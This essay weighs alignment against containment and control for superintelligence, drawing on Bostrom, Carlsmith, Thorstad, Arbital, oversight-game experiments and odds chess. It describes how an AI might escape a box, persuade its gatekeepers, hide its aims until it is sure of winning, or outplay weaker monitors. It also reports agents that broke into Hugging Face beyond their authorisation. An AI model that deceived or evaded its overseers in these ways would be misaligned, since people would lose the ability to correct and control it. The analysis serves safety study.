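# Is alignment the only workable way to make superintelligence safe, compared with containment and control?

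## The problem and the three strategies

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. Several companies are working towards one, and researchers disagree about what would make it safe. Most proposals fall under one of three strategies. Alignment means shaping the system's aims so that it does not act against people even when it could. Containment means isolating the system so that it can reach and affect only a small, fixed part of the world. Control means supervising and limiting a system in use so that it does no serious harm even if its aims are bad. Many researchers hold that only alignment can work in the end, because people would lose a direct contest with a superintelligence.

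Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an early description of superintelligence by I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected the machine to design a better one, which would in turn design a better one still. He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, uses a similar but more modest definition. His superintelligence must beat experts by a wide margin wherever that is possible, which excludes games as simple as noughts and crosses, but it need not be the most powerful system possible.

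Developers want such a system for the work it could do. People usually mention curing diseases, ending poverty and speeding up science, though Carlsmith grants that experiments and construction would still take time no matter how clever the planner is. The benefits he cares about most are help with making the next generation of AI safe, with governance, and with deciding what to do next. So part of the case for building a superintelligence is that it could help with the dangers of superintelligence. But he says that pursuing the benefits can lead people to lose control over what happens.

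The systems of late 2026 do not meet the definition of superintelligence, but they already complete long technical tasks with little supervision and sometimes act well outside what their developers authorised. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing them, AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answering questions) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack.

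### Aims that nobody chose

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its aims into it line by line. The system produces outputs, some procedure scores them, and training adjusts the system's many internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This selects for behaviour that scores well, but more than one aim can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose a company trains an AI to run a research laboratory, where it chooses experiments, orders materials, directs the staff and writes up results. Evaluators score its reports. The company wants an AI that aims to find out what is true, but training could unintentionally produce one that aims to write whatever the evaluators rate highly. As long as the evaluators can tell good work from bad, either AI will write good reports, so the scores won't reveal which one the company has. The two will behave differently when the laboratory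 reaches results that the evaluators cannot check, which is also when the company has most reason to want a superintelligence in charge.

Carlsmith mentions a less obvious case, in which developers train a system to be harmless and it might learn a version of harmlessness that includes minimising harm in the distant future. This would give the system a stake in events long after its task is over, even though the aim sounds benign. Müller uses King Midas to illustrate an older worry, that developers may get precisely the aim they asked for and find that they asked for the wrong thing.

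An unintended aim is not dangerous by itself. A laboratory AI that liked tidy graphs would be a nuisance at most. The argument that such aims lead to dangerous conduct relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the standard statement of the thesis, building on earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro. Bostrom uses the example of tax returns, which hardly anyone wants to file for their own sake. Most people file them anyway, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of what they care about. Similarly, the laboratory AI may place no value on its own existence but could still have a reason to stay in operation, because it cannot finish its experiments once it is switched off. It also has a reason to keep its present goals, since a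 successor with different goals would not pursue the present ones.

Bostrom's second claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very clever system would not necessarily see that its aims were bad. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and that skill can serve any end. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones training will tend to produce.

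In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that the usual argument for instrumental convergence confuses the claim that power, resources and survival would be useful to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with most of his plans, but he doesn't try to become one because he doesn't think it would be worth the effort. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to fetch you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to take over the world first, because that would only delay the milk.

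Gallow then tests the second claim formally. He represents an agent's desires as a function that assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, draws the function at random, and asks which choices become likelier than chance. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to luck, choices that preserve the agent's desires, and choices that keep more options open later, but no comparable bias towards survival or gathering resources as such. He concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default. His result weakens the argument, but only to a limited extent, because training does not draw desires at random. Gallow acknowledges this but sets it aside. His result therefore doesn't predict how a trained system will behave, and neither does Bostrom's thesis.

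*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quotes an early reply to Bostrom from the writer Kevin Kelly. Kelly expected engineers simply to reprogram any AI that misbehaved, and he could not see what an AI would gain from being unalterable. It would be able to keep pursuing its present goals. One of Gallow's findings supports Bostrom on this point, though Gallow doubts most of the larger argument.

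Carlsmith now accepts much of this criticism. His earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), included the premise that some AI systems would seek power in unintended and very damaging ways because of problems with their objectives. In his later essays he says that he left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague, and he spells out when it would lead an AI to "go rogue", that is, to seek power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, for instance by escaping, deceiving people or resisting shutdown. The AI has to make plans and stick to them. It also has to care about consequences in the world over a long enough period for stolen power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, has little time to steal computers and use them. Finally, it has to prefer its best rogue option to its best honest one.

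In the laboratory example, that last comparison has several parts. Suppose the AI could take over the company's accounts. Whether it tries depends on how much it wants what the money would buy, how much it minds the steps required (lying to the staff, say), how bad it would find getting caught, and how satisfied it is with running the laboratory as asked. It also depends on its chance of success. If success is almost certain and the AI has many routes to choose from, most of the other considerations matter much less. Carlsmith thinks much of the force of the classic case for worry comes from imagining an AI in that position.

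### Limiting what a system can do, or choosing what it wants

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted the possible remedies into two groups: capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which influences what it wants to do. *Superintelligence 13* lists the main methods of capability control, and the EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists those of motivation selection. The table shows them alongside the three strategies.

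| Bostrom's method | What it involves | Nearest strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Keeping contact between the system and the outside world to a minimum | Containment |
| Tripwires | Testing the system without its knowledge and shutting it down if it crosses a line | Control |
| Incentives | Arranging the system's surroundings so that cooperation pays | Control, or a bargain |
| Stunting | Holding down the system's abilities or its information | Containment or control, of a weaker system |
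| Direct specification | Writing down the goals or rules | Alignment |
| Domesticity | Giving the system modest aims of narrow scope | Alignment |
| Indirect normativity | Giving it a way to work out the right values, in place of a list | Alignment |
| Augmentation | Starting from a mind with acceptable aims and making it more able | Alignment |

According to a summary from the think tank IEET, Bostrom holds that either kind of method would have to be in place before an AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be too late to impose one.

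Carlsmith's newer pair of categories covers nearly the same ground. Motivation control shapes what an AI wants, and option control shapes what choices it has. Bostrom's scheme encourages readers to pick a side, whereas Carlsmith complains that writers on alignment have fixed on the two extremes: an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, or barriers that would hold against any motives. Societies ordinarily combine the two approaches. They keep crime down partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong, and they don't require people to be trustworthy with unlimited power.

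Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* divides option control into restricting an AI's rogue options and making the honest option more attractive, for example by rewarding cooperation. Restrictions can apply to the AI's abilities or to its environment, which includes oversight as well as fixed barriers. Containment relies on the barriers, while control relies mostly on oversight. Limits on ability can only be partial for a superintelligence, because an AI too limited to outdo people at most cognitive tasks is by definition not superintelligent.

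Writers use "control" in different senses. Bostrom called the whole subject "the control problem" and counted motivation selection as one of its solutions. Müller distinguishes a narrow control problem (how people stay in control of an AI once it is superintelligent) from a wide one (how to make sure that the AI turns out well for people), and notes that some writers call the wide one value alignment. Carlsmith uses "control" in both of his terms. Someone who says "we must solve the control problem" may therefore be calling for alignment. Alignment can be compared with control only if "control" has the narrower sense of supervising and limiting a system that is in use.

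### One laboratory under each strategy

Under alignment, the company lets the AI run the laboratory. The AI has the budget, network access and the authority to hire, and the company benefits from its full capabilities. This strategy depends on the AI's aims being right and staying right in situations that no test covered, and the company must have good grounds for believing so before it hands over control. If the aims are wrong, the company has already given away much of the power that a rogue system would otherwise have had to seize. Carlsmith makes the general point that power people grant voluntarily makes rogue behaviour more effective.

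Under containment, the AI sits on an isolated machine, reads the laboratory's data and answers questions, and people carry out the experiments. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied this kind of system in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They called it an Oracle AI, meaning one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and found that even this presents considerable challenges. The company now relies on the isolation being complete apart from the answers, and on its scientists being able to judge those answers. The AI is also less useful to the company, because it advises the laboratory instead of running it. Tighter isolation makes it less useful still, because an AI needs some contact with the world to be of any use.

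With control, the AI runs the laboratory from day to day, but the company assumes that it may be looking for a chance to do harm. People and weaker AI systems review its actions, its spending is capped, hazardous work needs a signature, and someone can shut everything down. These measures don't depend on knowing what the AI wants, but they do depend on reviewers recognising harmful actions in time. That becomes harder as the capability gap between the AI and its supervisors widens. A reviewer who cannot follow the chemistry can still check that the form is signed, but this gives the company less protection than it thinks it has.

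A sensible company would combine these strategies. It would try to give the AI decent aims, keep it off systems it doesn't need, and audit it, which is roughly how companies treat human directors. Carlsmith thinks option control is most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent. He thinks people will likely also need a mature science of motivation control by the time anyone builds a superintelligence.

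### How strong is the claim?

The claim that alignment is the way to make superintelligence safe can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The weakest claim for alignment is that it is the best strategy, meaning that it offers more safety, or more benefit for the same safety, than containment or control. Someone can believe this and still think containment would work, with drawbacks. The choice then depends on how much usefulness isolation gives up, how many resources supervision requires, and how long alignment would take to get right.

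A stronger claim is that alignment is necessary, so that no superintelligence will be safe unless its aims are acceptable, whatever other safeguards are in place. Bostrom argues for this claim. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction hosted at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives his argument roughly as follows. People can control an intelligent system either by containing its capabilities or by selecting its motives; containing its capabilities is ineffective; therefore people need methods that work on its values. The conclusion follows if both premises hold. A single convincing design for keeping a badly motivated superintelligence harmless would refute the second. The first is open to Carlsmith's complaint about extremes, since a barrier too weak to hold against the worst motives might be enough against middling ones. Some alignment would still be needed, but much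 less than it would take to make an AI safe with unlimited power. Carlsmith's own view is close to the stronger claim, though he qualifies it with "likely".

The strongest claim is that alignment is the only viable strategy. This means that alignment is necessary, that it can be achieved, and that it would be enough without much help from containment or control. Alignment could be necessary without being achievable or sufficient. If it were necessary but unachievable, the right conclusion would be not to build superintelligence, so defenders of the strongest claim need separate grounds, perhaps political, for ruling that option out. Some who lean toward this claim adopt the non-adversarial principle, the design rule that operators and AI should never come into conflict, so that barriers serve only as a fallback.

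Much of the disagreement is about how useful temporary measures are. *Superintelligence 13* compares capability control to slowing down AI research, because it stalls a dangerous system without making its full abilities safe to use, and meanwhile someone less careful may build an unconstrained one. The guide also says this might be too pessimistic, since a restrained AI could be nearly as useful as a friendly one, or could at least help people reach a more stable situation. If so, a strategy that fails against a superintelligence might still help people reach one safely, and the strongest claim would be false even if the claim of necessity were true.

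## The argument against a contest with a superintelligence

People who think that only alignment can work often start from the non-adversarial principle, which rules out conflict between operators and AI. The standard statement is Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*. Arbital is an online reference work on AI alignment, with many articles by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of superintelligence. The case for the principle comes down to five steps:

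1. A misaligned system that can plan will search for ways round whatever restrains it.
2. If the system is much more able than people, its search will cover strategies that people cannot list in advance.
3. The restraints have to hold every time, whereas a single failure may be final.
4. So nobody can be confident that the search will go on finding nothing.
5. So developers should never run a system that carries out such a search.

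Arbital describes an AI as a search through possible plans. If somebody asks it to put a strawberry on a plate, it looks for a plan that ends with a strawberry on a plate. Suppose a company disconnects its laboratory AI from the internet because it fears what the AI would do there. If the AI searches for a way back online, the company is safe only as long as that search fails, and its engineers can't check or block routes they haven't thought of.

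Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. In the extreme case, they would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it. His example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person could follow a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because it relies on facts that nobody knew yet. If a superintelligence knew facts that people have not yet discovered, its supervisors could read its plan and still not see why it would work.

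Arbital also argues against letting the machine search for ways to hurt people, even when the restraints hold. People start every computation the machine runs, so this search is at best a waste of electricity. Arbital compares it to building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

### The reactor shell and the off-switch

The principle leaves room for barriers. Nuclear power stations have a concrete shell around the reactor in case the core melts down, but operators don't treat the shell as a reason to allow a meltdown. Arbital recommends that developers think about isolation in the same way. They should design an AI that would be safe with internet access, and then leave it disconnected anyway. If it did try to escape, they should be astonished and look for the assumption that had failed, rather than congratulate themselves on the barrier.

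An off-switch raises the same issue. Arbital focuses on how to make the AI want the switch to exist, rather than on how to stop it from disabling the switch, which might be an engineer's first instinct. If the laboratory AI would rather stay on, it has reason to plan around every safeguard the company adds, and the company has to think of each plan first. An AI that wants its operators to be able to stop it would make no such plans. Nobody yet knows how to build in this attitude reliably, since almost any task gives a system some reason to keep running.

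Yudkowsky, in *Niceness is the first line of defense*, advises developers to begin their design as if barriers did not exist, so that they concentrate on an AI that would not want to hurt people however much power it had. Arbital turns this into a test of whether the AI would cause a disaster if it suddenly became all-powerful. This is one of the extremes that Carlsmith complains about, but the non-adversarial principle itself is less demanding. Arbital distinguishes directing an AI towards the right action, limiting what it thinks about, and opposing what it tries to do, and it objects mainly to the last. An AI that never makes plans about computer networks is not in a contest with the people who guard them, even if its other aims are imperfect.

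### How fast the odds fall

The Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings, gives a rough idea of how quickly a contest becomes hopeless. If the stronger side's rating is higher by *d* points, the weaker side's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

counting a draw as half a win. At a gap of 200 points the weaker side can expect 24% of the points. At 400 it can expect 1/11, or about 9%, and at 800 it can expect 1/101, or about 1%.

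The formula assumes that a single number captures each side's skill, that only the difference between the numbers matters, and that neither side starts with an advantage the ratings leave out. It also assumes that extra skill keeps helping. In noughts and crosses it doesn't, because two perfect players always draw, even if one is far cleverer at everything else. Nobody has measured the gap between people and a superintelligence, or knows whether supervising one is more like chess or noughts and crosses. So the formula shows how steep the decline could be, but it can't be used to calculate the odds for an actual superintelligence.

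A second calculation concerns restraints that have to hold repeatedly. If a barrier fails with probability *p* each time, it survives *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. A barrier that holds 99% of the time therefore has about one chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000 attempts. To have a 99% chance of surviving that many, it could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, express the same idea as a half-life, the time after which the chance of still having control falls to one half. A barrier that holds 99% of the time has a half-life of about 69 attempts.

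This model assumes that the attempts are independent, that the barrier never gets better or worse, and that a failed attempt has no consequences for the system. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. In the extreme case where the outcomes are completely dependent, the barrier might have a 99% chance of being completely sound and a 1% chance of having a hole that the system is certain to find on its first attempt. The barrier would then have a 99% chance of withstanding 1,000 attempts, the same as its chance of withstanding one.

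A failed attempt could also get the system shut down. Suppose that supervisors notice half of the failures and shut the system down for good when they do. Its chance of ever succeeding is then about 2%, however many times it is willing to try. If they notice only one failure in ten, the chance is about 9%. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, makes a similar point in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025). Getting past a refusal takes only one success, but an attacker who has to avoid detection must do so on every try. His example is people who misuse AI, though he told a critic that he thinks the point applies more widely.

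Detection helps much less against a system that waits. In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), one participant argued that an AI that cared only about making paperclips would pretend to be friendly and hide its real aims until it was nearly certain of victory, and the other participant agreed. Such a system might make one attempt instead of 1,000, at a time when the barrier was weak. The 99% figure would then be misleading for a different reason, because it would describe the barrier's average performance.

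### What happens when the supervisor is weaker

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how supervision changes with the capability gap between a system and its supervisor. They had language models play four games in which a "Houdini" tried to defeat oversight and a "Guard" tried to prevent it. They paired many models of different strengths, recorded which won, and gave each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and fitted lines to show how skill at each game rose with general ability.

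The fitted lines give these estimates of successful oversight when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two opposing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other villagers to identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

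The figure for Debate looks better than it is, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The other figures are close to the 9% that the plain Elo formula gives for a 400-point gap, but only by coincidence. The formula uses the gap in skill at the particular game, which can be larger or smaller than the gap in general ability.

These estimates already allow for help from models of intermediate strength. Engels and colleagues call this nested oversight: a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to check a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Whether the extra steps help depends on which side has the advantage when abilities are equal. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that Guards and Houdinis of equal ability are evenly matched. Closing a 400-point gap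 in one step succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points each succeed with probability 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6%. If Guards instead have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed 58% of the time. Nesting can therefore extend an advantage the supervisors already have, but it can't create one in an evenly matched game.

Engels and colleagues compare their work with safety standards in other fields. American regulators, for example, want the chance of damage to a reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. A supervisor who succeeds 10% of the time falls far short of that standard.

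Other results from the same experiments are less discouraging. In Mafia, general ability helped villagers more than it helped the hidden enemy. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often, but only because more of their hidden functions worked. The functions that worked were no better at getting past the Guard than those from weaker models. In Wargames, stronger Houdinis did hardly any better, so the low figure there is probably due more to the game's difficulty for a Guard than to the Houdini's extra ability. The Houdini's rating also stayed flat in Debate, but the game guarantees this because two Houdinis argue against each other and one's gain is the other's loss.

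None of the games is much like supervising a superintelligence. The researchers told the Houdinis to misbehave, and models following such instructions may show less skill than a system pursuing its own aims. In Wargames, another language model decided who had won, and a model that can describe an escape convincingly may not be able to carry one out. The experiments support the claim that a weak supervisor is often at a serious disadvantage, but they don't establish how often supervision fails in general.

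### Chess with missing pieces

People usually have advantages over the AI systems they supervise. They own the machines, write the rules, and can shut the systems down. Chess offers unusually clear data on how much intelligence it takes to overcome a bad starting position. Volunteers have trained versions of the chess program Leela Chess Zero to play with pieces missing.

| Contest | Engine's handicap | Opponents | Result for the engine |
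|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem, November 2025, slow games | A rook | Strong amateurs and masters, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Online blitz since February 2025 | A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Online blitz challenge, March 2026 | A queen, in return for a knight | Titled players | Only one challenger finished ahead, 20–14 |

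Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the slow games, in which the engine started without one rook and took 22 of the 31 available points. Before the event, most players would have expected a master with an extra rook to win easily. The human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and were offered prize money for wins and draws, while the engine played at blitz speed on a home computer. By the Elo formula, the engine's score corresponds to a rating about 155 points above the field, which gives it a performance rating of 2321 without the rook.

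The human winners needed to play almost perfectly. They all won with an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by another chess engine, and some players lost with 90–92%. The engine they played complicated the position until its opponent made one serious mistake, and then usually won through smaller mistakes. This helps show why it is hard to make restraints hold every time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a more dramatic example from March 2026. The only successful challenger, Jeffery Xiong, has a blitz rating above 2700, and he had a losing record on his first day.

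But the same data show that a handicap can be large enough for a person to break even. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman (2025) reported that breaking even in blitz against the version that starts without its queen took a Lichess rating of 2767 when the engine had white, and 2607 when it had black. Moving first was therefore worth 160 points to the engine. Extra time to think helped the human much more. With the engine a rook down, it performed about 600 points worse in slow games than in blitz, even though it played quickly in both.

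Reducing the engine's options also worked. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a collection of results from 2025, someone who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess describes beating the engine, after several attempts, when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter's explanation was that the engine had so few moves left that it was possible to check each one for danger. The winners in Jerusalem had also simplified their positions. If the comparison carries over, supervisors should want to deliberate slowly and leave the system few possible actions.

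The statistics from casual play probably make the engine look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop once they start winning but stay interested while they are losing, and that they play worse because they copy the engine's fast pace. The results from Jerusalem are more reliable because the games there had prize money and a long time limit.

Another difference is how much practice the system gets. The odds versions trained against models of human play, and their developers have adjusted them over more than a million games. A system under supervision might get no practice against its supervisors, and it would have a lot to lose from a failed attempt.

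### Setting the rules

Unlike chess players, developers choose the starting position. A beginner with a king and queen against a lone king can learn to win every time, however skilled the opponent. Advocates of containment think developers can start with a similarly decisive advantage over a superintelligence.

A chess player with only a king is helpless because the rules specify every legal move. Yudkowsky notes that a novice can't contain a strong chess program on the board, because the novice can't foresee its moves, but can easily contain it in the wider world, because the program won't knock the board over. A superintelligence that understood the wider world better than its supervisors would not have that limitation. Developers can restrict only the actions they know are possible, and the laws of physics may allow a machine to do things its manual doesn't describe.

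This reply is strong where people understand a subject poorly, as with human psychology, and weaker where they understand it well. No degree of intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemistry, and a system that can affect only a few well-understood things may have no way to win. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether anyone can build such a narrow setting and still get useful work out of the system, which is the central problem for boxing. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* largely agrees with advocates of control that people could stop an AI of roughly human ability from escaping, but doubts the strategy for other reasons. Odds chess does little to settle that dispute, though it is good evidence against the idea that a structural advantage always beats intelligence.

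### Whether a superintelligence would seek power

The argument so far assumes that the system is looking for a way out. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has shown this to be likely in the form that an argument for catastrophe needs. Like Gallow, he distinguishes finding power useful from pursuing it. He distinguishes both from a stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue things like power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AI systems would lack similar scruples.

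The best-known attempt at a mathematical proof is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and it assigns them the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are 24 ways to do this, and in 18 of them, or 75%, the highest value goes to a state other than being switched off. With 100 possible states, the share rises to 99%. The real theorem deals with sequences of states over time, but it uses the same kind of counting. Shutdown closes off nearly every option, so under most ways of shuffling the rewards, an agent does better by avoiding it.

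In reply, Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents will go there. So either developers can remove the danger by adding a Dreamland, or a sensible agent will treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, and counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. He adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. There are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the road than to help her, but this doesn't make a decent person any more likely to harm her.

 

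His objection to the theorem is convincing, but it leaves open what training will produce. Thorstad expects capable systems to learn human values reasonably well. He reports asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up the research. The refusal shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is much weaker evidence of what a system would do with real power. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it.

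The non-adversarial principle also rests on a weaker assumption than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A system with no goal of ruling people can still look for ways around its restraints because they obstruct an ordinary task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went well beyond their authorisation, which is a problem whether or not they planned to take over the world. Thorstad's criticism is a stronger objection to the claim that one failure may be final. For a failure to be final, the system must have a takeover option, meaning a course of action with a real chance of permanently ending human control, and must prefer to take it.

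If Thorstad is right about training, acceptable aims would be easier to produce than pessimists think, which would make alignment more feasible. But that would not show that people could restrain a superintelligence with bad aims.

### Whether humanity could survive one

Barak accepts that some superintelligences may be misaligned but denies that this has to be fatal. He argues that the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He points out that North Korea, with its present weapons, might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Likewise, a misaligned superintelligence would be much less dangerous in a world where other superintelligences were working for people.

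Barak treats intelligence as a product of computing power. Some of the world's computing power will go to attackers, some to defenders, and the rest to ordinary business. More intelligence makes both attackers and defenders more effective, so he expects the present order to last as long as defenders hold a sufficiently dominant share. He also doubts that intelligence is what attackers usually lack. Citing Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001, he suggests that better intelligence would often have helped the defenders more, and that attackers who had foreseen the consequences might not have attacked. Very large attacks are also disproportionately difficult, so killing everyone would be far harder than scaling up smaller attacks suggests.

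One critic in the comments replied that superintelligence could compress a century of technological progress into about five years, and that defenders would need an answer to every lethal technology that resulted. If defenders had a 95% chance of coping with each of ten such technologies, and the outcomes were independent, they would have about a 60% chance of coping with all ten. Barak objected that the critic seemed to assume an infinite advantage for attackers. The critic denied this and gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825. Stopping it would have taken a finite effort, but far more than anybody at the time could have managed.

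Another commenter doubted that the good systems would be there to help, because the most powerful AI could copy itself until it occupied most of the available computers, and systems that developers trained in similar ways might turn out misaligned for the same reason. Someone else answered that different companies would produce systems with different values. Barak's argument depends heavily on whether those values would differ, since additional defenders add no protection if they all share the same flaw.

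He also concedes that people would have no hope against a hostile superintelligence that had no rivals. What he rejects is the idea that people can survive only if every superintelligence is aligned. The systems he relies on for defense still have to be on people's side, and he wants a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to go to safety research, monitoring and protection. His position therefore requires most, but not all, of the world's powerful systems to be aligned.

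### Align it or do not build it

The case against a contest is strongest when a single system is far more capable than its supervisors, can act in many ways, and has a goal that people would try to block. Safety would then depend on the supervisors foreseeing the plans of a system that plans much better than they do. The case weakens as the capability gap narrows or the system's options shrink, and the chess results suggest that a big enough handicap can outweigh a great deal of skill. So the argument does not rule out supervising weaker systems or keeping barriers around an aligned one.

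Even where the argument succeeds, it shows only that developers should not run an unaligned superintelligence. They can avoid that by aligning the system or by not building it, and none of the five steps gives a reason to prefer aligning it. The argument therefore does not show that alignment is the only viable strategy.

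## Containment by isolation

Developers who rely on containment try to isolate the system in advance so that it can't do anything consequential. This is usually called boxing, Bostrom's term. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore describe two difficulties with it. The system might find a way to act on the world directly, or it might persuade somebody to let it out.

### What a box cuts off

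An AI can affect the world through networks, machines, and the people who talk to it. The AI also needs these channels to do useful work, so restricting any of them makes it less useful to the company.

If the laboratory AI has a network connection, it can order supplies, search the literature and rent extra computers, but it can also copy itself to those computers or break into other organisations' systems. A strict box therefore has no connection, and staff carry the data in by hand. An AI that controls the laboratory's robots can run experiments all night, including some that nobody approved. If the company takes the robots away, its staff have to do the work at human speed.

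Removing the cables doesn't isolate a computer completely, because its electronics also give off radio waves. The IEET summary of Bostrom suggests a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Engineers understand these problems fairly well.

Conversation is harder to deal with because the company can't cut it off and still learn anything, and whatever the scientists read may change what they do. If the AI recommends a compound and they make it, the AI has acted on the world through them without leaving the box. Limiting what the AI knows might make it less able to manipulate people, but *Superintelligence 13* warns that a strong AI may infer a lot from very little information. The AI would learn something from the laboratory's records about the people who kept them.

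*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, in which the most secure arrangement makes the AI useless and so defeats the purpose of building it. The practical question is how useful an AI could still be if it were isolated enough to contain it.

### Sealed systems, oracles and proofs

A completely sealed system sends nothing out, which makes it very safe, but switching it off would be just as safe. The main reason to run one would be to study it, and researchers can't do that without letting some information out. Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfect box in which experts test a superintelligence before deciding whether to release it. They cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody should ever release it. His caution makes sense if the system might behave well during the tests to get out.

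An oracle is less isolated, since it answers questions. In 2002 Yudkowsky role-played a boxed AI and, by his account, talked a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Alfonseca and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign that an oracle could manipulate its keepers. A role-play between two people is weak evidence about how often this would happen, but if a person can do it at all, it would be rash to assume that a superintelligence can't.

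Yampolskiy suggested letting the oracle answer only yes or no, which leaves hardly any room for a persuasive speech or a hidden instruction. Each answer carries one bit of information, so 20 answers can convey any one of 2^20, or about a million, possible messages. A page of 2,000 characters can convey any one of about 2^2,000, even if each character of English carries only one bit on average.

Limiting a superintelligence to one-bit answers doesn't make those answers true. If scientists ask whether a drug is safe, the harm from a false "yes" depends on what they do next. If they start a cautious trial that they would have been willing to run anyway, the lie mostly wastes their time and money. But if they rely on the answer to give the drug to a million people, it could kill many of them.

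Bostrom proposed building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. This helps if the oracles go wrong independently, but much less if they share a flaw from similar training or if each can work out which lie the others would tell.

An oracle's aims matter too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an oracle would have a reason to escape, because outside the box it could get more computing power and perhaps control which questions people asked. Developers could try to remove that reason by building an oracle that only wants to answer questions truthfully, but giving a system precisely that aim, and keeping it stable, is an alignment problem. Boxing was supposed to work without solving alignment, though this problem may be easier than making an AI safe to run a laboratory.

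In mathematics, people can use an AI's answer without trusting the AI. They write down a statement, the AI searches for a proof, and a small, simple program checks the proof line by line. Only the checker's verdict leaves the isolated system. If the axioms are sound and the checker works, the checker can't accept a proof of a false statement, however clever or malicious the AI is. The AI could still withhold a proof, so its failure to produce one shouldn't count as evidence that the statement is false.

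Arbital's *Oracle* considers a system that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. According to the article, developers might be able to build this system safely, but nobody can see how to use it to save the world. This may slightly understate the system's value, since many questions about software are mathematical, and it would be valuable to know for certain that a hospital's or a bank's software meets its specification. But a proof can't settle most of what the laboratory wants to know. Whether a compound cures a disease, for example, has to be tested in a trial.

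The company could ask for more than a verdict, such as a design for a new chip and a proof that it works as specified. This makes the arrangement more useful but also more like an ordinary oracle, since the design has to leave the box and the proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify.

### Why Bostrom expects the box to fail

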